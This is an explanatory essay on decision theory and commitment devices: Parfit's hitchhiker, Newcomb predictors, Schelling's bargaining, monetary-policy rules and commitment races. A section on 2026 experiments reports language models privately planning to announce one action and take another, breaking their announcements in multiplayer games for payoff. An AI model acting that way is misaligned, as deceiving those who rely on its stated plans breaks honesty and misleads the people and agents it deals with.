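The hitchhiker's promise is harder to sustain because the hitchhiker has to keep it. A driver who is sure of payment ignores a shifty look and gives the lift anyway, so the hitchhiker could refuse to pay without risking the lift. If the driver loses something by making the trip, then in the only equilibrium without randomisation, the hitchhiker would not pay and the driver leaves without him.

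Van Damme and Hurkens's reply also carries over. Suppose the trip costs the driver $500, and the driver reads hitchhikers correctly 90% of the time. In one equilibrium, 90% of hitchhikers would pay, and the driver takes everyone who looks honest and leaves behind about one in 800 of those who do not. Somebody who looks dishonest is equally likely to be a payer or a cheat, so the driver loses nothing by occasionally refusing. The small risk of being left behind makes paying and cheating equally good for the hitchhiker, at about $998,900 each. The few cheats give the driver a reason to keep paying attention to who looks honest, and the promise still retains nearly all of its value.

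Bagwell's argument holds the other side's expectations fixed while the agent considers a change of strategy. It therefore applies when those expectations come from a theory of how people behave or from general experience, such as the driver's experience with other hitchhikers, but not when they come from examining the agent itself. If the driver became confident by working out what this hitchhiker's choice rule would do, a different choice would have led the driver to expect something different. A functional agent counts that difference when it values its strategies, so it pays.

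### An evolutionary model

Topper tested functional decision theory by letting simulated agents compete and reproduce. The first game was a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 7 each and two defectors got 4 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1.

The population had 10,000 members, divided equally among functional agents, agents that always cooperated, and agents that always defected, which stood in for causal agents. Before each game, both players received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The functional agents cooperated with anyone who appeared functional and defected against everyone else. After every 100 games, Topper copied 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers; removed 1%, favouring low scorers; and gave 0.1% a type at random.

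In the first generation, functional agents could expect 6.8 points per game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. The functional agents went on to take over, and they also did so with weaker signals if these were at least about 65% accurate. At 60% and below, they judged cooperation too risky and always defected, so they did exactly as well as causal agents. They also won when they started as a small minority, but they needed mutation to become common enough to find each other. Without mutation, the causal agents kept a lead of about nine to one.

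Topper's second game was the transparent-box problem. When the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000 and the predictor was right 99% of the time, functional agents soon took over. Topper then randomized the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, keeping the accuracy above 50%, and functional agents quickly came to dominate in three of six runs.

Better-than-chance prediction is not always enough, because the accuracy required depends on the payoffs. If the large prize is H and the small one is L, leaving the small one behind is worthwhile only if the accuracy is above H / (2H − L). This threshold is 50.03% when H is a thousand times L, but two-thirds when H is twice L. Below the threshold, functional agents take both boxes too, and neither type has an advantage.

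Topper's results depend on signals that agents cannot fake. None of the competitors in the prisoner's dilemma looks functional and then defects. Against a functional agent, such a mimic would get 10 points nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise, for an average of 9.4, while a real functional agent averages 6.7. The model shows that willingness to cooperate can spread once others can detect it, but it does not show that this willingness would remain detectable when mimics score higher.

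Topper also claims that functional agents have "costless commitment". A causal hitchhiker would like to bind itself to paying, which usually requires giving something up, whereas a functional hitchhiker pays by choice and doesn't need to bind itself. Topper adds that this kind of commitment works better the more accurately others can predict the agent.

The qualification is important because an updateless responder may have to pay to make its strategy known, even though it doesn't need a device to bind it, as an updateful responder does. A responder whose strategy is known to half of all proposers earns $4.50 a game on average, and would earn $9 if all of them knew it. It would therefore pay up to $4.50 a game for a way to show everyone its program.

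### What real predictors go by

Topper assumes that the signal in the model comes from the agent's type. Neal asks what an actual predictor could use to forecast people's choices in Newcomb's problem.

A predictor could sort people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy, then find out how each category tends to choose. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. A predictor with only this information can correctly predict the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. This is far above the 50.05% accuracy at which an evidential agent starts to prefer one box.

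An experiment published in 1992 suggests that such accuracy is realistic. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. That figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the results.

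Neal argues that people should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories. Their choice is associated with the contents of the box only because the two share causes, such as a person's upbringing. For someone who knew exactly what these causes were and how they worked, taking both boxes would clearly be better. Since this is true whatever the causes are, Neal concludes that taking both is also better for someone who does not know them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this step, as Neal acknowledges. A person's choice is evidence about the box until they learn the causes, so Ahmed sees nothing wrong with choosing differently before and after learning them.

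The same problem arises for the hitchhiker. Suppose the driver judges hitchhikers by their clothes, half of all hitchhikers are well dressed, and 80% of the well dressed would pay, compared with 20% of the others. The driver takes only the well dressed and is right 80% of the time about both payers and cheats. But clothes alone decide who gets a lift, so a hitchhiker gains nothing by being willing to pay. The threshold of 50.03% is therefore meaningful only if the driver would have judged this hitchhiker differently had its strategy been different.

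Updateless agents may disagree about whether to pay this driver. A causal one refuses because its strategy does not affect its clothes. An evidential one may pay because, under a prior that is uncertain about how it is dressed, paying is evidence of being well dressed.

According to Neal, functional decision theory faces an awkward choice in such cases. A predictor that uses categories does not model the agent's decision function, which suggests that an agent following the theory should take both boxes. That agent would usually end up poorer than people who take one box, and the theory's supporters would lose one of their main arguments against causal decision theory. Alternatively, the agent could suppose that if it chose differently, the earlier people whose choices informed the prediction would have chosen differently too. Neal calls this hypothetical "rather extravagant".

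Neal argues that to be right about people 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate their thoughts in detail. A person deciding what to do could not then tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Taking one box costs them $1,000 if they are the original, but puts $1,000,000 in the original's box if they are the simulation. If they consider both equally likely and care about the original's welfare, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average, so even a causal agent takes one box.

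This reasoning can also give an updateful responder a reason to refuse $1. Suppose the proposer tests every offer on a copy of the responder that cannot tell it is a copy and wants the original to do well. A responder that sees an offer of $1 should think it at least as likely as not that it is the copy, since the copy sees every offer and the original sees only one. If it expects to refuse everything else below $9, refusing $1 gains the original $8 if the responder is the copy and loses $1 if it is the original. At even odds, refusing gains $3.50 on average, so it refuses. But if it expects to accept $2, refusing $1 gains the original only $1 if the responder is the copy and loses the same amount if it is the original, so being simulated does not guarantee that an updateful responder will hold out.

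## How commitment devices work for an updateful agent

An updateful responder accepts $1 even if it had firmly resolved to hold out for more. But before the proposer moves, it can sometimes change the game so that refusing is its best or only action after a low offer. It then refuses anything below $9 while using the same choice rule as before.

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around this idea. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "weakness is often strength", because a party that visibly cannot yield leaves the other side to choose between yielding and getting nothing. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled first having the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of a book on game theory, and then seeing examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

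A commitment device adds a node at the root of the game tree, where the responder decides whether to get the device. Getting it leads to a changed ultimatum game worth $9 to the responder, while declining it leads to the original game, worth $1. By backward induction, the responder takes any device that costs less than $8. Refusing low offers is subgame-optimal with the device but still subgame-suboptimal without it, so a proposer that sees no device offers $1.

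### Removing the option to accept

Suppose the responder answers through a machine. Before the offer arrives, the responder permanently sets the machine to reject anything below $9. Eight of the responder's nine nodes now have only one action. At the ninth, where the offer is $9, the responder can still accept or refuse, and it accepts. The proposer gets nothing from any offer between $1 and $8 and gets $1 from an offer of $9, so it offers $9.

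The machine must let the responder accept the offer at the ninth node, because if it rejected every offer, both players would get nothing and the responder would have done better without it. Schelling distinguishes two kinds of commitment. In some games, a player only needs to fix a single action in advance, as when a driver speeds up until they can't stop and the other driver has to yield. A threat requires a conditional commitment, which fixes one response if the other side complies and another if it does not.

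Schelling gives several examples of people who benefit from lacking an option. Negotiators can hold a position more firmly if a law limits what they may concede and the legislature will not meet in time to change it. A small force of troops that cannot escape makes a promise of full resistance more believable. Lacking an option also protects people from threats. If a time lock prevents bank staff from opening the vault, a robber gains nothing by threatening them.

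### A forfeit for accepting

The responder could instead keep the option to accept but make it expensive. Suppose it signs a contract to pay a third party an amount F if it ever accepts less than $9. Accepting an offer of $x below $9 is then worth x − F, and refusing is worth 0. F must be more than $8 for refusal to be better at all eight nodes.

| Forfeit | Lowest offer the responder accepts | What the responder keeps |
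|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | $1.00 |
| $2.50 | $3 | $0.50 |
| $5.50 | $6 | $0.50 |
| $7.50 | $8 | $0.50 |
| $8.50 | $9 | $9.00 |

A forfeit that is too small doesn't help the responder. With a forfeit of $5.50, the proposer has to offer $6, but the responder accepts and pays $5.50 of it to the third party. The responder is sure to avoid paying the forfeit only if it exceeds $8.

In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house at any price above $16,000 would then leave him worse off than walking away. Any forfeit of at least $4,000 would have the same effect. With a forfeit of $3,000, the seller could hold out for nearly $17,000, and the buyer would gain almost nothing.

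Schelling also points out that the seller can undo the buyer's commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at that price, so it has reason to agree. In the ultimatum game, the proposer could pay the holder of the forfeit $1 to cancel the contract, offer the responder $1 and keep $8. A responder offered $1 could also pay the holder 50 cents for its release, which would leave the responder and the holder better off than if the responder refused the offer.

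The forfeit therefore works only if nobody can reach the holder in time or if the holder has its own reason not to bargain. Schelling suggests betting with many people at once, so that buying them all off would cost too much. He also imagines firms whose business depends on never renegotiating.

Promises avoid this difficulty because the recipient can hold the forfeit. If Parfit's hitchhiker could sign an enforceable contract with a penalty of more than $1,000, its best action after reaching town would be to pay the driver. The driver wants the money and has no reason to release the hitchhiker for less. Schelling observes that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden but lets them borrow and make contracts.

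### Handing the choice to a delegate

A delegate helps only if its incentives differ from the responder's. A delegate hired for a tenth of the proceeds, for example, will accept $1, since ten cents is better than nothing.

Suppose instead that the delegate charges a flat fee of $1 and would lose $2 of future business by settling for less than $9, so it refuses every lower offer. The proposer offers $9, and the responder keeps $8 after paying the fee. If the proposer can bribe the delegate, however, a loss of $2 is too small to prevent a deal. The proposer gains $8 when the delegate accepts $1 instead of holding out for $9, so the delegate must stand to lose at least $8. The responder must also be unable to dismiss or overrule the delegate when a low offer arrives.

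Insurance companies are delegates of this kind, according to Schelling. A company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it needs to protect its reputation for later accident claims. Union leaders who want $2 but expect management to offer $1.60 can put themselves in a similar position by persuading the members that any competent negotiator could get close to $2. They would then risk losing their posts if they accepted much less.

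### Reputation in repeated play

Suppose the responder plays repeatedly, each time against a new proposer who knows its record. Proposers offer $9 if the responder has never accepted less, and $1 if it has. A dollar in the next game is worth δ dollars to the responder today, a dollar two games away is worth δ², and so on.

If the responder accepts a low offer of $x, it gets x now and $1 in each later game. If it refuses, it gets nothing now and $9 in each later game. Refusing is better if

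8δ / (1 − δ) > x

This requires δ above 1/9 for an offer of $1 and above 1/2 for an offer of $8. The responder's full strategy is therefore subgame-optimal if a dollar in the next game is worth more than 50 cents today. Once the responder has accepted a low offer, a refusal can no longer repair its record, so it accepts every offer, as the proposers expect.

Reputation makes holding out possible but does not guarantee it. If every proposer offered $1 regardless of the responder's record, the responder would do best to accept every time, and that is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The threat to reject low offers stops being credible if everyone knows which game is the last. The responder would accept $1 in that game, so it would have no reputation to protect in the game before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier game.

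A responder can also maintain a reputation when proposers are unsure of its payoffs. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a gang that extorts money from a different business each day. The owner offers a high or a low sum, and the gang either takes it or kills the owner. Owners think the gang may be reckless, meaning that it kills anyone who makes a low offer. On any one day, a rational gang would rather take the low sum than kill the owner, but accepting it once would show that the gang was not reckless. It therefore acts as a reckless gang would, and the owners pay the high sum.

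All of this requires publicity. Schelling notes that a party cannot stake its reputation on a position if outsiders never learn what it first demanded or what it finally got.

Repetition can support promises too, and the parties can create it by dividing one large exchange into small ones. In Schelling's example, two people agree to give a million dollars each to the Red Cross, but each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. The two farmers could exchange help day by day. In theory, though, if both sides knew which instalment was the last and cared only about money, neither would pay it, and by backward induction neither would pay the earlier ones.

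### A taste for refusing unfair offers

A responder may also hate accepting an insulting offer. If the humiliation of accepting $3 feels as bad as losing $4, then accepting is worth −$1 to it and refusing is worth $0. This changes the payoffs in the same way as a forfeit, but the proposer has no third party to buy off.

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions such as anger evolved partly because they work as commitment devices. Someone prone to anger will retaliate even when doing so leaves them worse off, and others can tell because anger is hard to fake. Schelling had made a related point that a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

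The laboratory acceptance rates that Yudkowsky reports show how much such a taste could be worth. Multiplied by what the proposer keeps, they give its average earnings from each offer:

- offering $5 brings in 0.96 × $5 = $4.80
- offering $3 brings in 0.45 × $7 = $3.15
- offering $1 brings in 0.20 × $9 = $1.80

Even a completely selfish proposer should choose the even split from these three. People's willingness to refuse raises the best offer from $1 to $5, but not close to $9. For an offer that high, responders would have to dislike accepting $8 out of $10 so much that they would rather get nothing.

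The proposer needs to know only how often people in general refuse low offers. A responder who would gladly take $1 also gets an offer of $5, because the proposer cannot tell it apart from responders who would refuse $1. If this responder also had a taste for refusing low offers, it would not get a better offer unless proposers could detect that taste.

These experiments do not show whether people refuse low offers because of their payoffs or because of the way they choose. People accept $2 far more often if they know that the rules kept the proposer from offering more. Anger would explain this, since there is less reason to be angry with someone who had no choice. But a policy of refusing in order to influence proposers would also explain it, because refusing cannot influence a proposer who could not have offered more. People may also refuse out of habit, because in ordinary life others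 hear about it when someone accepts a bad deal.

People may also stick to a plan because of how they see themselves. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* gives the example of a recovering alcoholic whose sobriety has become part of her identity. She stays sober because drinking would threaten that identity, without calculating how one drink would affect her later behaviour. If breaking the plan would feel bad enough, keeping it can be the best action at the node where she is tempted.

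### Rules and discretion in monetary policy

The best-known application of commitment devices is in monetary policy. A central bank can reduce unemployment for a time by creating more inflation than people expected when they agreed on wages and prices. Economists often represent the bank's problem by a loss that it wants to keep as small as possible:

L = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is a positive number that measures how much the bank values a surprise. The first term is the harm done by inflation and the second is the benefit of inflation above expectations.

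People form their expectation πᵉ first, and the bank then chooses inflation π with πᵉ fixed. Raising inflation slightly adds harm at rate π and benefit at rate b, so the bank raises it until π = b, whatever people expected. People who understand this expect b from the start, so inflation doesn't surprise them, unemployment doesn't fall, and the loss is b²/2. If a rule bound the bank to zero inflation, people would expect zero, and the loss would be 0.

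With b = 4 and inflation in per cent, the losses are as follows.

| | Bank chooses 0% | Bank chooses 4% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | −8 |
| People expect 4% | 16 | 8 |

Whatever people expect, 4% inflation gives a loss 8 points lower than zero inflation does. The bank therefore chooses 4% and, because people expect this, ends up with a loss of 8 when it could have had 0. Announcing a target of zero does not help, because if people believed it, the bank would still choose 4%. An updateless bank that knows people will predict its strategy correctly sets πᵉ equal to π before it compares strategies. This makes the second term of the loss zero, so the bank chooses zero inflation.

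Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed this with a more general measure of social welfare. They call a policy "consistent" if it is best in each period given everything that has already happened. Such a policy produces too much inflation, and unemployment is no lower than with stable prices. The policymaker in their model looks ahead, is well informed, and wants the same things as the public.

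Their general argument uses two periods. Let S be social welfare, p₂ the policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions in the two periods. A change in p₂ affects S directly and through x₂. If people foresee the policy, it also affects S through x₁. A policymaker who chooses in the second period leaves this last effect out, because x₁ has already happened. The omitted term is

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

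The first factor measures how the later policy affects the earlier decision, and the bracketed term measures how that decision affects welfare. Choosing the later policy afresh gives the best result only if one of the two is zero. This is the same anticipation problem as before, with the public in the proposer's place.

Kydland and Prescott apply the argument to a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to live. If people build houses there anyway, the government will find it worthwhile to build dams and levees. People know this, so they build. A law against building would solve the problem, but a warning that the government won't build dams would not. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

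Kydland and Prescott suggest a delay as the commitment device. Congress would pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only two years later. By then people would have had time to adjust their wages and prices, so legislators could not gain from a surprise. In the formula, π − πᵉ would be zero, leaving only the harm from inflation to consider.

Governments can also delegate the decision to an independent central bank. Suppose the government's b is 4, but it appoints a banker whose own b is 1. The banker chooses 1% inflation, people expect 1%, and the loss to society falls from 8 to 0.5. A banker who cared only about inflation would reduce the loss to 0, but in a real economy such a banker would do little to soften an unexpected recession. The appointment also has to be hard to reverse. If the government could overrule the banker after people had agreed on their wages, they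 would expect it to, and inflation would return to 4%.

Many countries reformed their central banks from the early 1990s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces these reforms to research that the two economists began. It says the reforms were arguably a cause of the low and stable inflation that followed, which is a weaker claim than that the model has been proved right.

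Reputation can replace part of a formal rule. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, find an equilibrium in which inflation is between the rate under discretion and the rate under the ideal rule. The simple model shows why. Suppose people believe in a target π* until the bank misses it, and then expect inflation of b for one year. By missing the target, the bank gains (b − π*)²/2 this year and loses (b² − π*²)/2 next year. If δ is the weight it gives to next year, the lowest target it will keep is

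π* = b × (1 − δ) / (1 + δ)

With b = 4, this rate is about 0.2% if δ is 0.9 and about 1.3% if δ is 0.5. The less the bank cares about the future, the closer the rate comes to what it would be if the bank chose afresh. A binding rule would do better, because the best rate is zero when a policymaker commits in advance and everybody knows it. Barro also finds this in *Reputation and monetary policy*.

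### What a device requires

An updateful agent may have no commitment device available. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. For example, a buyer can use a bet on the price of a house as a commitment only if the courts enforce bets. *Being serious about non-commitment* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2006) studies a planner whose successors will discount the future differently. If the planner cannot bind them, they will carry out only a plan that each of them would choose for itself.

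The agent must also foresee that it will need the device. In counterfactual mugging, it learns of the bet too late to commit, and a naive planner does not expect to need a commitment.

A commitment device works only if the other side knows about it. If the responder secretly sets its machine to reject low offers, the proposer offers $1, the machine rejects it, and the responder loses the $1 it would have received without the machine. If proposers notice the machine with probability r and otherwise offer $1, the responder's expected payoff with the machine is 9r dollars minus the machine's price, compared with $1 without it. At a price of $2, the machine is worth buying only if r is above 1/3. The other side may therefore try to avoid finding out about the device. Schelling points out that someone who cannot receive messages is hard to threaten.

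Timing matters just as much. Once the proposer has offered $1, a device that prevents acceptance costs the responder a dollar and gains it nothing. A central bank that adopts a zero-inflation rule when people expect 4% suffers a loss of 16 in the first year instead of 8, because the rule cannot undo the expectations people have already built into their wages. If people believe the rule from then on, the bank's loss is 8 lower in every later year, so the change can still be worthwhile. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed would avoid most of the extra first-year loss, because people could adjust before the rule took effect.

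Finally, the terms have to be clear. Schelling warns that any room for judgement weakens a threat, since both sides will want an excuse not to carry it out once it has failed. A union committed to a wage of $2 may settle for less if management adds fringe benefits whose value in wages is hard to calculate. If the proposer could add a gift of uncertain value to its $1, the responder's contract would have to specify whether the gift counted.

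### Rewriting the choice rule

An agent that could rewrite its own choice rule would not need a separate commitment device for every game. But a causal decision theorist would make only limited use of this ability, because it would value a rewrite only for what the rewrite causes.

Suppose a causal agent can install any rule at noon on Monday and expects to face the transparent boxes later in the week. If a predictor will examine the agent on Tuesday, the new rule will affect what the predictor puts in the second box. Installing "leave the $1,000 behind if the second box is full" raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010, so it installs that rule.

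Now suppose another predictor examined the agent on Sunday and has already filled the second box or left it empty. Nothing the agent installs on Monday can change what is inside, and taking both boxes always brings in $1,000 more than taking only the second. The agent therefore adds an exception to take both boxes when the prediction was made before the rewrite. A good predictor would have foreseen this on Sunday and left the second box empty. The agent will usually leave with $1,000, even though it rewrote itself before it saw the boxes.

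The exception applies to any prediction that the rewrite cannot affect, even one made after the rewrite. For example, it covers a forecast that a predictor makes on Thursday from a copy of the agent's program taken on Sunday, before the rewrite. In the ultimatum game, the rewritten responder insists on $9 from proposers that inspect its new program, but still accepts $1 from one that relied on the old program. An evidential agent would not make this exception before seeing the boxes, because its choice of rule would be evidence about the forecast made from the Sunday copy.

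The agent also chooses its new rule using everything it has already learned. If it knows that Omega's coin came up tails, it has no reason to install a rule that pays $100. The rewritten agent behaves much like an updateless causal agent whose prior is its beliefs at noon on Monday. Meacham's cohesive agent does not need such an opportunity to bind itself.

### Announcements by language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language models keep to an action they have announced. The rules of the game set no penalty for breaking an announcement, so it is not a commitment device, and an updateful agent that cares only about its payoff should ignore it.

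Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games for groups of three to five players. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally and each can order a cheap or an expensive dish. In another, players decide how many tokens to put into a shared pool. The researchers told each model to maximise its payoff, and told it what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced. The model then chose its real action in private. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

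On average, the models broke their announcements 56.6% of the time, ranging from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when it benefited them without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when it benefited them at the group's expense. In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed little or no recognition that they were breaking a promise.

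The announcements clearly did not bind the models, but the overall rate is hard to interpret. In some cases the announced action was already the best one, so a model gave up nothing by keeping to it. The models' restraint about acting at the group's expense may also come from a general tendency to cooperate, which they could show without having announced anything. The researchers also assigned the announcements, rather than having the models write them, so that every model would face the same situations.

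In the second experiment, the models wrote their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw every player's action and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

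When all five players were copies of the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games where the models broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements matched a private plan to announce one action and take another. However, a written plan may not reflect everything that determined the choice.

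In the restaurant game, a player can break an announcement without being selfish. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each player gets 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. But whatever the others do, a player gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 usually announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. Llama broke its announcements just as often, but it announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned an average of 2.99.

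Repetition made some announcements more accurate. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, but their orders had not changed and they still earned 2. A commitment device would instead have made them order the cheap dish they had first announced.

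A player could do worse by believing the others' announcements. A single Llama player among four copies of Claude tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. It averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude players averaged 2.62.

### Forgetting as a device

Software might be able to commit in a way that people cannot, by provably erasing part of its memory. Schlegel and Sun study this possibility, which they call conditional recall. An agent could run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. If that program deletes certain information after use, others can trust that the agent won't have it later.

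One of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, is a shopkeeper who sells one item a day to the same customer for two days. The item is worth the same to the customer on both days, and the shopkeeper thinks any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the customer buys on the first day, the shopkeeper learns that the value is high and raises the price. The customer foresees this and is less willing to buy on the first day.

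In the equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day. The price rises to 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought, and otherwise stays at 0.3. A customer with a value of exactly 0.6 gains 0.3 by buying on the first day and nothing on the second, or 0.3 by waiting, so only customers with higher values buy straight away. The shopkeeper earns

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

A shopkeeper who is certain to forget the first day cannot use a first-day sale to raise the price on the second. Customers then have no reason to avoid buying on the first day, and the shopkeeper charges 0.5 on both days. Half of all customers buy each day, so average total revenue is 0.50 per customer. Forgetting removes an option that the shopkeeper would have used on the second day and that would have reduced its revenue on the first.

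The targets of a threat can use forgetting too. If all the business owners in the extortion example erase their memories of the gang's record, and the gang sees them do it, killing someone no longer builds a reputation, so the gang accepts low payments. An owner who forgets alone gains nothing, because the gang would still kill that owner to build its reputation with the rest.

Forgetting would not help the responder in the one-off ultimatum game. If it could not remember the offer, it would have to decide without knowing the amount. Accepting would always earn it at least $1, so it would accept, and the proposer would offer $1.

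The proposal also depends on others being sure that the information is gone. An ordinary program could keep a hidden copy. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this, but Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have extracted protected data from them by watching how a chip uses its memory and how long its operations take.

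## What happens when several agents can commit

An updateless responder gets $9 only from a proposer that plays subgame-optimal strategies. A proposer without that restriction could settle in advance on offering $1, whatever the responder's strategy. If the responder has also settled on refusing anything below $9, both get nothing, whereas two updateful players would have divided the full $10 between them.

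### Two players that hold out

The outcome depends on who can hold out, meaning who can settle on a strategy and stick to it even where it is subgame-suboptimal.

| Who can hold out | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $9 | $1 |
| Only the proposer | $9 | $1 |
| Only the responder | $1 | $9 |
| Both | anything from $1 to $9, or nothing | the rest, or nothing |

If both agents can commit, every division of the money is an equilibrium. For any amount k, "offer $k whatever happens" and "refuse anything below $k" are best replies to each other. Agents that don't have to act optimally in every subgame can therefore reach more outcomes, but this doesn't determine which one they reach.

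Game theorists have proved similar results, called folk theorems, for many kinds of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players who can commit can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, provided each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Agreeing on which outcome to choose is difficult. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can drive straight on or swerve. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to this.

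Players can also clash without misjudging the payoffs. Suppose the responder thinks that the proposer is committed to offering $1 with probability c, and otherwise makes the best offer against the responder's strategy. Refusing everything below $9 is worth $9 × (1 − c) to the responder, while accepting anything is worth $1, so the responder holds out if c is below 8/9. The proposer reaches the same threshold when choosing between a firm offer of $1 and a safe offer of $9. Even if each is 80% sure that the other will hold out, each expects $1.80 from holding out and only $1 from giving way.

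### Commitment races

Suppose each player can read the other's program before choosing its own strategy. A responder that reads "offer $1 whatever happens" does best to accept $1, and a proposer that reads "refuse anything below $9" does best to offer $9. Each player would therefore like to commit first and let the other read its program. If both commit to these strategies before reading, the responder refuses the $1 offer and both get nothing.

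In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions can get caught in commitment races, where they want to commit as soon as possible even though committing too soon can be disastrous. These agents do not care whether someone else's malice produced their present options, so they give way to a bully that committed before them.

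Martín Soto points out that an agent can lose its advantage without seeing its opponent's move. Just thinking about what the opponent will do may convince the agent that the opponent will stand firm, which makes giving way look best. An agent may therefore decide to stop thinking and commit at once, while it still has little idea whether the opponent will yield.

One reader of Soto's post doubted that updateless agents could race to commit first, since an agent calculating its decision is only discovering what its program was always going to do. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result in advance. Each may believe that its choice affects the other's, for example because the other is roughly simulating it, and each may think for a longer or shorter time before acting on this belief. Committing "first" here means committing after less reasoning about the other agent, regardless of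 which one commits earlier in time.

### Soto's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

An updateless agent keeps its strategy when it learns that someone else has committed. Soto argues that such an agent still faces a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the benefits of being hard to influence.

In one of Soto's examples, Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical question, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that has not worked out the digit gives each answer a probability of one half, so it wants to commit to paying. If it works out the digit and lets its choice depend on the answer, it loses the benefit of that commitment. But knowing more mathematics could help it in many other situations, most of which it cannot foresee.

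The agent might try to learn everything and then decide which information to use. Soto replies that this decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so others could still influence it. If the decision did not depend on that information, the agent would be updateless.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to remain ignorant. Information should harm it only if a perverse agent punishes it specifically for knowing something, and the punisher should lose by doing so.

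Soto agreed that an updateless agent can let its actions depend on what it learns, and said that describing such agents as scared in the post was an exaggeration. But the agent must still decide from its prior which actions should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and their strategies may clash. Soto also did not expect greater intelligence to guarantee a solution. A Go player who improves can beat a fixed opponent more easily, but gains no such advantage over a copy that improves too.

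The ultimatum game shows how much can depend on the prior. Suppose the responder refuses any offer below $9, but can recognise proposers that are committed to offering $1 and considers making an exception by accepting $1 from them. Let c be the share of proposers that are committed whatever the responder does. Of the rest, let e be the share that would commit if the responder made the exception but would otherwise offer $9.

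- Without the exception, the strategy is worth 9 × (1 − c).
- With the exception, it is worth c + (1 − c) × (9 − 8e).

The exception is worthwhile if c is greater than 8e × (1 − c). If a tenth of proposers are committed regardless, fewer than about 1.4% of the others can be willing to exploit the exception before it stops being worthwhile, and this limit rises to 12.5% if half are committed. As Yudkowsky says, an updateless responder can safely read every proposer's program. But two responders with different estimates of c and e will adopt different strategies, and neither can revise its choice after meeting a committed proposer.

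### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits early may also have overlooked a possibility. Ordinary conditioning cannot correct this, because the agent gave all its probability to the possibilities it knew about and has none left for a new one. In a proposal called open-minded updatelessness, the agent constructs the prior it should have had, then follows the strategy that would have been best under that prior.

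Its main example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move before choosing her own. A normal predictor foresees Alice's strategy, swerving if she would dare against a daring opponent and daring if she would swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. Always daring gets her 0, so she chooses that strategy.

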